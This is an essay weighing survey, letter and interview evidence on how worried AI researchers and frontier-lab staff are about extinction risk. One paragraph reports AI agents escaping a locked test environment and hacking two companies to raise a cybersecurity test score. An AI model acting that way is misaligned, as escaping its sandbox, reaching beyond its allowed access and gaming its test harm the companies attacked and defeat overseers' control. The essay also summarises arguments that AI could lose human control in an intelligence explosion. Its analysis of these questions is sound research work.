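AI Impacts cut the 2,052 replies to 1,580 by removing people it had invited by mistake, who made up 23% of those who replied. If the same proportion of the whole mailing list was invited by mistake, the response rate among the intended recipients was still about 10%, because removing the mistakes would reduce replies and invitations by the same proportion.

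The 2024 round can't have been the largest survey of AI researchers at the time by number of respondents, although AI Impacts calls it the largest. The same web page lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 round, and the University College London survey from the summer of 2024 had even more. The 2024 round's 1,489 answers are still enough that chance alone would move a figure of 51% by only two or three percentage points either way.

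The survey's age is a bigger weakness, because the answers date from December 2024. Someone whose first paper appeared in 2024 could not take part, and those who did may have changed their minds after nearly two years of new AI systems. The survey is good evidence of what published researchers thought at the end of 2024 but weaker evidence of what they think now, especially about dates, since the forecasts moved by 18 years between the 2022 and 2024 rounds.

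### Lab researchers missing from the list

The most obvious coverage gap is that the survey probably reached few frontier-lab researchers, which AI Impacts attributes to the labs publishing less. A researcher who trained models at a frontier lab throughout 2023 but published nothing in the surveyed venues would not have received the survey.

These people may well think differently from the rest. The agreement between industry and academic respondents in 2023 doesn't rule this out, because "industry" covers every company whose staff write papers, not just a handful of labs. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It reports interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several American universities. The academics were more sceptical than the lab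 researchers that AI could set off explosive growth by speeding up its own development. But 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and those 20 probably included people from both groups. Interviews with 25 prominent people can show that a disagreement exists, but not what proportion of lab researchers is on each side.

Suppose the missing lab researchers make up 10% of everyone who ought to be in the survey, and 90% of them put the risk at 10% or more. Both numbers are invented, and the second is deliberately high. The overall share giving at least 10% would then be:

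(0.9 × 51%) + (0.1 × 90%) = 54.9%

Including the labs would raise the result by about four percentage points. Even if every missing researcher put the risk at 10% or more, the total would be only 56%. If the missing tenth gave an average of 40%, the mean across the three versions of the question would rise only from 18.2% to about 20.4%.

The effect on timelines could be larger, at least for the near future. The combined forecast is an average, so if a tenth of researchers were missing and all of them were certain of HLMI by 2027, including them would have raised the 2023 round's figure for that year from 10% to 19%. The even-odds year of 2047 would have moved only a few years earlier. Lab researchers may not all have been so certain, but the example shows that their absence matters most for near-term forecasts. It therefore matters more to a government preparing for an early arrival of HLMI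 than to one that only wants to know the even-odds year.

If each researcher counts equally, then, the missing lab staff could hardly change the survey's result on risk. Their absence matters much only if lab researchers' opinions deserve far more weight than other researchers' opinions, and that depends on what people inside the labs know.

### Which groups replied less often

To see how people who responded in 2023 differed from those who didn't, Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. They then checked whether groups that replied less often also gave different answers.

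| Group | How often they replied | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | The same 5% median for an extinction-level outcome as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee | 59% gave "extremely bad" effects of HLMI at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents |
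| Researchers in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee | A 10% median for an extinction-level outcome among those with a first degree from Asia, against 5% for North America and Europe |

Company researchers replied at a rate of just under 10%, compared with 15% overall. This matters little for estimates of the danger, because company researchers and academics both gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI. Company researchers were slightly more hopeful about the benefits, with a median of 12.75% for an "extremely good" outcome, compared with 10% among academics.

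Region is the only characteristic in the table for which a group both replied less often and gave a markedly different risk figure. People who had studied in Asia replied less often, were more worried than others, and expected HLMI 11 years sooner. AI Impacts therefore says that an unbiased sample would have made AI look riskier and closer. The correction to the dates would be small. About 39% of those who forecast HLMI and gave a region had studied in Asia. If they replied only 84% as often as the average invitee, their true share was about 46%. Giving their forecasts seven more percentage points of weight would move the average date by less than a year.

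Only about one in ten respondents and one in ten non-respondents were women, so their lower response rate can't have changed the totals much either.

Grace and colleagues also conclude that seniority made little difference to views on extremely bad outcomes. That is true if seniority is measured by citations. Among researchers with at least 10,000 citations, 56% gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance, almost the same as in the full sample. The difference was clearer for time in the field. The share was 54% among those with at least five years in their current field, 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least twenty. The decline is modest, and the survey can't show whether experience makes researchers less worried or whether less worried researchers stay longer. Still, giving more weight to veterans would slightly lower the share.

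### How much non-response could change the result

Checks of this kind can only compare characteristics that someone can look up, not what the 90% of invitees who didn't reply think about extinction. Those invitees might be far less or far more worried than the people who replied.

Suppose 100 researchers are invited, 10 reply, and about five of those put the risk at 10% or more. The true share among all 100 would be about 5% if none of the 90 who didn't reply agreed with those five, and about 95% if all of them did. Without some assumption about the people who didn't reply, the survey can't rule out anything between these two figures.

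A better response rate would still leave wide limits. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and at that rate the limits would be 13% and 87%. The same analysis suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, which is roughly what AI Impacts got in 2024. Its response rate was therefore normal for a survey of that size, but that isn't evidence that its respondents are typical.

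It is more useful to ask how strong the bias would have to be. Call researchers "worried" if they give an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance. Let *s* be the share of worried researchers among those who replied, and let *r* be how many times as likely they were to reply as everyone else. The true share *p* is then:

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*))

With *s* at 51% and an overall response rate of 10%, the formula gives these results:

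| Worried researchers' likelihood of replying, compared with others | True share who are worried | Response rate of worried researchers | Response rate of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% | 8% | 15% |
| Equally likely | 51% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 times | 41% | 12% | 8% |
| 2 times | 34% | 15% | 7% |
| 3 times | 26% | 20% | 7% |
| 5 times | 17% | 30% | 6% |
| 9.4 times | 10% | 51% | 5% |

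If the true share were only 10%, worried researchers must have been more than nine times as likely to reply as their colleagues. That would mean half of them answered an unsolicited email that didn't mention their worry, while only about one in twenty of their colleagues did, which is very hard to believe.

It is much easier to believe that worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as unworried ones. In 2023 academics were more than one and a half times as likely to reply as researchers in industry, probably for reasons unrelated to extinction. At a ratio of two, about a third of the field would be worried rather than half. A cautious reader could reasonably use a range from a third to a half, though the bias may run the other way.

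The survey's median is more sensitive to response bias than this range suggests. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from HLMI. If those people were just 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share was below half and the true median was below 5%. The claim that the typical researcher gives at least 5% may therefore not hold under even a mild bias, though the claim that a large minority see a serious risk can hold under quite a strong one.

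Non-response also complicates comparisons between rounds. Across all three versions of the extinction question combined, about 46.5% of respondents were worried in 2023 and 51% were in 2024. If worried researchers were as likely as others to reply in 2023 but 1.2 times as likely in 2024, that would produce the whole increase even if no researcher changed their mind. The response rate fell by a quarter between the two rounds, so a shift of that size in who replied is quite possible.

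Grace and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (20%) took part in their survey. The median probability they gave for an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI was 2%, compared with 5% in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. Since Zhang's survey had a higher response rate, the gap could mean that AI Impacts attracts slightly more worried people. But AI Impacts' 2016 survey also had a higher response rate than its 2023 survey, and both had a median of 5%. Differences in year and questionnaire could explain the gap just as well, so it is only weak evidence of bias.

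### Grace's replies to her critics

The data don't support the objection that sceptics gave up when they reached the questions about extinction, leaving the worried respondents to answer them. AI Impacts reports that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the final page. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and the most-skipped question had a 90% answer rate. Half the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Katja Grace answers this and the other main objections to the survey in her FAQ.

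Grace then considers the worst case, in which the least worried 5% of people all left early and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question. Adding them back would still leave the median at 5%. This argument is convincing, but it covers only people who started the survey.

In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing, about 15% of everyone who opened it. They could see the first three pages, and the third mentions human extinction. Many had probably left before that page or were busy. If all of them would have put the risk below 10%, the share of researchers putting it at 10% or higher on the general question would fall from 47% to 40%. That change is noticeable but not large, and it rests on an extreme assumption.

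Another objection is that people who work on AI safety, meaning the prevention of disasters from advanced AI, are especially keen to take part. Grace accepts that they are probably more likely to reply, and a few people wrote to make sure that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But she argues that there are too few of them to matter. When the survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option that described the subject as a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of these people were worried about extinction and were removed from the results, the share of worried researchers on the 2023 question would still be 41%.

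Grace's best-known reply concerns respondents at the other end of that scale, who had given the subject little or very little thought. At most, it had come up in conversation a few times. They can hardly have taken part because they were worried about extinction, yet in 2023 their median estimate of the probability of an extinction-level outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Grace concludes that highly concerned people can't be responsible for the headline figure, because it stays the same without them.

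That conclusion is sound, but it answers only half of the objection. Leaving out worried people, who may have been more likely to reply, doesn't correct for the unworried people who never replied. A researcher who deletes the email because they think the subject is nonsense will also be missing from the group who had barely thought about it. And because so many people choose 5% or 10%, two groups can have the same median but differ in how many give 10% or more. The vague invitation and the $50 protect against this bias better than the comparison of medians does.

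Estimates of how many people refuse because of their opinions are mostly guesswork. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 did so, and two of them mentioned effects they expected from such surveys, such as support for slowing AI down or too much attention to long-term risks. Both reasons suggest that the missing people are less worried than the average respondent. But these 12 people chose to reply, so they are a poor guide to the some 18,000 others who did not.

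Grace also considers whether recipients recognised the people behind the survey. In 2022 she sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each combination produced a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She points out that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the email at the same time. The similar rates still suggest that a logo associated with AI risk doesn't attract or repel many people.

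Grace proposes a better test, which is to pay some invitees much more than $50. More of them would reply, including people who normally ignore surveys. If their answers matched those of the ordinary respondents, there would be much less reason to worry about bias. If they were clearly less worried, the difference would show roughly how much too high the published figure is. AI Impacts paid participants about $100,000 in total in the 2023 round, so a larger reward for a few hundred people would be affordable. It would also do more to settle the argument than another round with the same design.

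### Polls in which people select themselves

The remaining doubts about AI Impacts' sample are much smaller than those about polls with no fixed list of invitees. One such poll was of a Harvard University audience, whose median was in the 40–60% band. Everyone in that audience had already shown an interest in the subject by attending.

A little self-selection can make a large difference to a poll's results. In 2024, 26% of the surveyed researchers gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 25% chance. If these researchers were three times as likely as their colleagues to attend a public event on AI risk, they would make up 51% of the audience, and the audience's median estimate would be at least 25%, even though nobody's opinion had changed. The Harvard audience was not a sample of AI researchers, so its members may also have started from different views. A poll like this can help measure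 whether a debate changes minds if the same people answer before and after it, but it can't show what experts or the public believe.

The Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers is closer to AI Impacts' survey and almost two years more recent. Playtech reports that 30.4% of the researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Still, 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, while 9.7% expected an extremely negative one.

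The sample is so small that the last figure represents about ten researchers. Playtech's headline figure, that nearly 40% want to slow the development of advanced systems, could be off by nine or ten percentage points through chance alone. A larger poll would reduce that error, but not the error that arises if worried people are keener to take part. According to Portfolio, hardly a day had passed in the weeks before the poll without someone from the industry warning about the dangers of AI. Researchers alarmed or annoyed by those warnings may have been especially willing to answer.

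We know whom AI Impacts contacted, how many replied and something about those who didn't, so a critic can estimate how much bias it would take to overturn its results. To do the same for the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, or for the newer survey that Sandle reports, a critic would need to know how each survey found its respondents and how many people declined. If people who favour slowing or stopping frontier development were twice as likely to take part, a result of 55% would mean a true share of 38%.

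## Establish what founders, lab leaders and staff believe

AI Impacts can publish a median for researchers because it wrote to a list of them and counted the replies. No published survey appears to have sampled a frontier lab's staff from a full list of employees and asked them about extinction. Anyone who reports what "the labs" believe is therefore generalising from interviews, posts, signatures and resignations. This evidence is useful, but how useful depends on how many people could have spoken up and how many did.

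### Surveys that reached some lab staff

For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people, some of them at OpenAI and DeepMind. Forty-four replied, or about 38%, well above the response rate AI Impacts gets. But he wrote only to people who worked on long-term AI risk, so the results don't show what engineers at those labs who worked on other things thought. The results are also five years old.

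For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25, or 14%. Only seven of the 25 worked at a frontier lab, and four more had left one. Ten of the 25 came through the interviewers' professional contacts or earlier participants' recommendations. The invitations also went to academics and others, so the 14% isn't a response rate for lab staff.

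*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had a larger list of 1,090 people, who were contacted by email. About 10% responded. The study compares safety researchers, AI researchers and engineers. People qualified with either a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning job or one published paper, so the engineers could have worked at a bank or at OpenAI.

The University College London survey has the same limitation. Karanam writes that industry researchers were no more likely than academics to name existential risk as their main worry, at about 3% in both groups. This is slight evidence against the idea that company researchers are generally more fearful.

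A proper survey would be easy to design, but the labs would have to hand over their staff lists. An outside body could draw names from the lists at random, promise anonymity and ask the AI Impacts question word for word. With 400 replies, chance alone would rarely move the result by more than five percentage points, and the response rate would show how large non-response bias could be.

### What the leaders have said

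Leaders are few enough to consider one at a time. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives figures for Dario Amodei and for Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Axios also reports Sam Altman's views in *Behind the Curtain* (2024) and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dnes.bg's *Работещите в сферата на ИИ са "искрено уплашени" за бъдещето на човечеството* summarises a recent essay by Amodei, and ACS, the Australian computing society, quotes Meta's chief scientist.

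| Leader | Date | Position | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2023 | Signed the statement on extinction risk | The statement's signatories |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2024 | AI will probably be great, but people must be careful not to destroy humanity | Axios |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" | Axios |
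| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2026 | The risks are serious, and companies and governments need time to deal with them | Dnes.bg |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Reported September 2026 | A risk as high as 20% | Axios |
| Shengjia Zhao, Meta | July 2026 | AI is advancing at a rate society "might not be ready for" | ACS |
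| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta | Reported 2026 | Talk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown | TVW |

Only two of these six people, Amodei and Musk, gave a number, so an "average lab leader's estimate" would be the average of those two. Neither number has a time limit. LeCun belongs in the table because he led AI research at Meta for years and still rejects the extinction argument, which shows that building these systems doesn't by itself convince people that they could cause extinction.

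The table omits leaders who say nothing about AI risk. *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), a company-by-company review by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews but the leaders of its parent company, Google, don't. Neither the Chinese company DeepSeek nor its leadership discusses them. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public, and Beijing has told the company not to talk to the media without approval. His silence is therefore very weak evidence of how worried he is.

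The most widely shared position is the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in 2023. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the heads of the three best-known labs, signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, who was then OpenAI's chief scientist.

These leaders were selective about what they signed. Earlier in 2023, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in AI development. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Musk was the only AI company leader who supported it. Unlike the pause letter, the statement called for no restrictions. The leaders' signatures are good evidence that they would publicly call extinction a serious risk, but weak evidence of what they would give up to reduce it.

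Sceptics will also sign a text if it is broad enough. LeCun agreed to the Asilomar Principles, an earlier set of guidelines for AI, despite his doubts about existential risk. A signature is therefore weak evidence of concern if someone who thought the risk was negligible could have signed the same text.

Some leaders moved closer to asking for restraint in 2026. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later said that AI development might have to slow down so that society could prepare for some of the new capabilities.

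Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Dnes.bg, he accepts that development should continue but wants more time to manage risks such as a swarm of bots taking control of the internet. Altman and Musk backed his proposal for a slower pace, industry-wide rules and independent monitoring.

Geoffrey Irving, the former lab researcher, thinks this amounts to little. In *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, he describes the companies' version of pacing as "don't speed up a lot" and says they should slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models that month, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one. The essay therefore shows which policy Amodei supports in public, but it doesn't update his 25% estimate, which he gave about a year before the Hugging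 Face breach.

### Over a thousand signatures

Staff have left far more evidence of their views than leaders have, most of it in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. The letter says there is "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. It doesn't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

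*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list from that day, lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison described the letter on his blog.

A thousand signatures is a small share of the staff at these companies, which employ tens of thousands of people. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces an estimate by Andrew Trask, who counted the signatures that evening and compared them with each company's employee count on LinkedIn.

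| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| All three | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

The Google figure is the least reliable. Its count of 10,219 employees appears to cover only DeepMind, but the signatories come from all over Google and include a security officer who works with Google Cloud's media clients. The true share is therefore below 1.9% for both DeepMind and Google as a whole. LinkedIn counts are also rough, because they depend on people keeping their profiles up to date.

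Later signatures don't change the estimate much. Even if all 1,324 had come from these three companies, they would make up only 5% of the total. A reasonable estimate is about one in 25 for the three labs together and about one in ten for Anthropic.

The share of technical staff who signed is probably higher. The letter was open to employees in general, and its signatories include a recruiter and several people in sales. If half of Anthropic's employees and 80% of its signatories do technical work, then about 16% of its technical staff signed.

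People who didn't sign the letter were not necessarily unworried. Some may never have seen it, some may have thought it too weak, and others may avoid petitions. Anthropic endorsed the letter and its chief executive signed it, so employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. The higher share of signers at Anthropic may partly reflect the company's support, or colleagues passing the letter around, and not only a difference in opinion.

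The letter shows that at least about 4% of staff at these companies were willing to endorse the claim that AI development might escape human control. The share who hold this belief could be anywhere from that figure to nearly 100%.

It also shows that concern extends beyond safety teams. The signatories include people who work on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Many senior people also signed, including Amodei, four other Anthropic co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

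But the signatories don't all fear the same thing. thezvi quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who describes a "deadly race" and says people must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another OpenAI employee, who signs as Vie McCoy, opposes stopping and looks forward to humans living alongside many superintelligences. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

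The letter's wording accommodated all three. In the same post, thezvi praises the letter for not spelling out the existential threat, because this let people sign without accepting a particular view of the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticizes this omission. He suspects that the public will read "emerging risks" as models that break into other companies' computers, while signatories mean machines that displace humanity. If he is right, some signatories are more worried than the text suggests. Either way, readers can't infer a probability of extinction from the letter.

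### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who had signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a post on X, he warned that AI "could kill us all" before the end of the decade and said that the people building it sincerely believe this. According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Axios reported that the post had more than 110 million views.

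He made three kinds of claim, and his resignation best supports the one about his own beliefs. He told the BBC there was "a strong chance" of humanity ending in the near term unless AI development slows, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Leaving a job is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, so there is little reason to doubt that he means it.

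Coxon's claims about the companies' conduct are harder to assess. A Fortune reporter (2026) criticised his post as vague because it offered no proof and named no project that anyone could shut down to avoid the danger. This is a fair complaint from a regulator's point of view, but it isn't evidence about whether Coxon is sincere.

Dnes.bg reports that he also told the BBC his colleagues fear the danger could arrive within two years, and that some are thinking of buying land because they expect instability. He was well placed to hear such conversations, and because he worked on pretraining, his account covers more than a safety team. News reports usually introduce him as a former Anthropic researcher, but TechSpot reports that he moved there from OpenAI only in July 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and at most ten weeks at Anthropic, so most of what he knows about lab staff presumably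 comes from OpenAI. He doesn't say how many colleagues he means or how likely they think extinction is.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported him within minutes. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" but didn't say how many people "we" covered. The figure of more than 10% within a decade is his own estimate, and neither statement shows that Anthropic or its typical employee shares it. He also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making sure that it does what people intend. His position makes him a much better source on that than on the opinions of several thousand colleagues.

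Less definite remarks received less attention. Hours before Coxon resigned, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. He was "honestly not sure", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Many of his colleagues may be equally undecided, but lists of people who either warn of extinction or dismiss it leave them out.

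### Interviews and anonymous remarks

The nonprofit Palisade Research has published video interviews with current and former lab staff at frominside.ai. The Czech technology site Smartmania reports that Irving compares the risk of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high.

Palisade says that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. It also says it broadly agrees with Coxon. So far it has published 12 of 22 interviews. Anthropic employees make up almost half of the July signatories, but the only one in the series is Jeffrey Ladish, who has left the company.

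These interviews can't show what proportion of staff agree with Irving. They are much better at showing why people hold their views and what they do about them. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Ladish left because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Both are worried but only Ladish left, so a low resignation rate wouldn't show that staff are unconcerned. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

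The BBC has quoted anonymous lab employees who mocked the warnings. Employees may find it easier to ridicule a colleague's fears anonymously, but readers can't check what these speakers work on or whether they have already spoken to another news outlet. A handful of such quotes can show that the alarm isn't unanimous, but not that most lab staff are unafraid.

Worried staff have had their own reasons for anonymity. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking for the freedom to criticise their companies over risk. Six withheld their names. The Hill quotes the letter's complaint that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". By July 2026, a letter from lab staff had attracted more than a thousand signatures, under a quarter of them anonymous. The later letter made a milder request and two of the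 companies backed it, so speaking out had probably become easier, and the growth in signatures may not be due only to more staff becoming worried.

### From a few voices to a whole company

The most common error is to count only the people who speak publicly. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) lists nine experts who warn that AI could kill everyone. Ninety would be easy to find, but even that longer list would not show what the thousands of colleagues who posted nothing that week believe.

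A second error is to treat safety teams as the whole company. Suppose a lab employs 5,000 people, of whom 300 work on safety. Say that 80% of the safety staff put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, and 20% of everyone else does. All these numbers are invented. The share across the company is:

(300 × 80% + 4,700 × 20%) / 5,000 = 23.6%

A journalist who interviews nine people from the safety team and three from elsewhere would expect about eight of the twelve, or 65%, to hold that view. Even if every interview were honest and accurate, together they would overstate the share of staff who hold it by a factor of nearly three.

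Treating leaders' views as their staff's is also risky. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that "in general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’* reports. If he is right, leaders' private estimates of the risk would be higher than those of their staff overall. But if Coxon is also right that senior people soften their views in public, their published estimates would be lower than their private ones. These effects would work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either. Marks also says that many staff "desperately want to slow down", according to The Washington Times (2026), which a survey could easily check.

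The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic plans to warn investors in its share offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A prospectus lists what might go wrong, however unlikely, so this warning shows that the company accepts the possibility, but it doesn't measure what its employees think.

Several apparently separate pieces of evidence come from the same people. Coxon, Hubinger, Nanda and Phuong all signed the July letter, as did Marcus Williams of OpenAI, the source of the 70% estimate. In these cases, the resignation in September and the interviews a few weeks later added detail from people who had already signed, though readers may take them as evidence from new people.

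### Lab scientists and academics on one paper

The comparison between researchers and builders is also less clear-cut when people from both groups write together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, has 22 authors. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as well as Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

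They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They argue that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that this could set off such an explosion. Whether it does depends largely on the returns to research effort, which they call *r*. As the easy discoveries run out, each advance takes more work, but better AI also supplies more workers. If *r* is above 1, the extra workers more than make up for the extra difficulty and progress speeds up, while if it is below 1, progress slows.

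Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They stress that the data are limited and that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent this speedup. They write that losing control of AI could, at the extreme, lead to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They call these effects uncertain but argue that the possibility is serious enough to need urgent attention.

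So senior builders and prominent academics can agree on how a disaster might happen, what remains unknown and what governments should do first. Their agreement doesn't refute the finding by Field and colleagues that academics were generally more sceptical of explosive growth. People who expect to disagree seldom write a paper together, so the 22 co-authors aren't a random sample, and neither are the people who signed the July letter.

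The author list also shows how hard it is to sort individuals into academics and builders. Anton Korinek lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as affiliations. Dawn Song is listed on the paper as a professor at Berkeley, but she signed "Pacing the Frontier" as a vice-president at Meta, so a tally of the two groups could count her twice.

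## Ask what each group is in a position to know

What Dawn Song can find out as a Berkeley professor and as a Meta vice-president matters more than which of the two she is counted as. A university researcher and a lab employee can be equally able and honest and still have seen very different evidence. Readers who can't check that evidence have to judge the people instead, and philosophers and sociologists have developed some sensible ways to do that.

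### How a layperson can choose between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks when a layperson has good grounds for believing one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past record. Interests can distort even sincere opinions, and Goldman thinks past record may be the best evidence. But we can already learn a good deal about researchers and builders from their arguments, their credentials and how many other experts agree with them.

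Goldman doesn't expect laypeople to follow a technical argument all the way through, but they can still watch how each side deals with objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't answer the main ones, that is some reason to think the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers are poor evidence, because they may only reflect practice at debating. In the 2016 exchange over superintelligence, for example, a reader with no computer science could notice that Dafoe and Russell accused Etzioni of asking about timing rather than danger, and that Etzioni never answered them.

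An anonymous survey can't provide this sort of evidence, because a researcher who enters 10% gives no reasons for others to examine. A chief executive who says 25% in an interview gives them little more. By this test, the paper in which Chan and colleagues set out how an intelligence explosion might happen is better evidence than either figure, because critics can attack each step and readers can see whether it survives.

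Credentials help less than they seem to. Goldman treats a credential as agreement among the people who award it that the holder has mastered the methods and basic facts of their field. A paper at NeurIPS is a sign that reviewers thought a piece of machine-learning research was sound, and a job at OpenAI is a sign that interviewers thought someone could help build models. Neither the reviewers nor the interviewers were testing anyone's judgement about whether humans will lose control of AI, and it is hard to imagine what such a test would be.

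Agreement is the evidence people cite most often, as when a headline counts 1,580 researchers or a thousand signatures. Goldman uses probability theory to show that a second expert's agreement may add nothing. Let *H* be the claim that AI is seriously dangerous. The strength of the evidence from one expert, X, who believes *H* is the ratio:

P(X believes *H*, if *H* is true) / P(X believes *H*, if *H* is false)

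When a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the reader multiplies that ratio by another:

P(Y believes *H*, if X does and *H* is true) / P(Y believes *H*, if X does and *H* is false)

If Y believes whatever X believes, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to do so whether or not *H* is true.

Suppose a reader gives *H* a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and an expert is twice as likely to believe *H* if it is true as if it is false. Learning that the expert believes *H* raises the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently raises them to 4 to 9, or 31%. If other experts only repeat the first one's view, the probability stays at 18%, however many there are.

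The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople should treat experts as independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share influences, even when they haven't influenced one another directly. This concern clearly applies to the letter from lab staff. Its signatories at Anthropic work together, see the same internal results and could read one another's names on the list, so 533 of them provide much less evidence than 533 strangers would. Colleagues can still add evidence if they have tested each other's reasons and would have objected to bad ones.

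Published researchers are spread over many more institutions, which makes their opinions more independent, but they read the same papers and hear the same famous warnings. In 2023 even respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave a median of 5%. Grace cites this in the survey's defence, but it also weakens the figure as evidence of danger. People who have barely considered a question are probably repeating what they have heard or picking a small round number, and either way their answer would be much the same if the danger were imaginary.

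### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

Politicians often have to make a technical decision before scientists have agreed. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) ask whose knowledge should count when that happens. They distinguish contributory expertise, which people have if they can do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which a good critic has. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their later book, describes the critic as someone who "May understand, but cannot do". The notes rank beer-mat knowledge, such as knowing how a bishop moves without being able to play chess, far below both. A minister who has learned to define "alignment" has roughly that level of knowledge.

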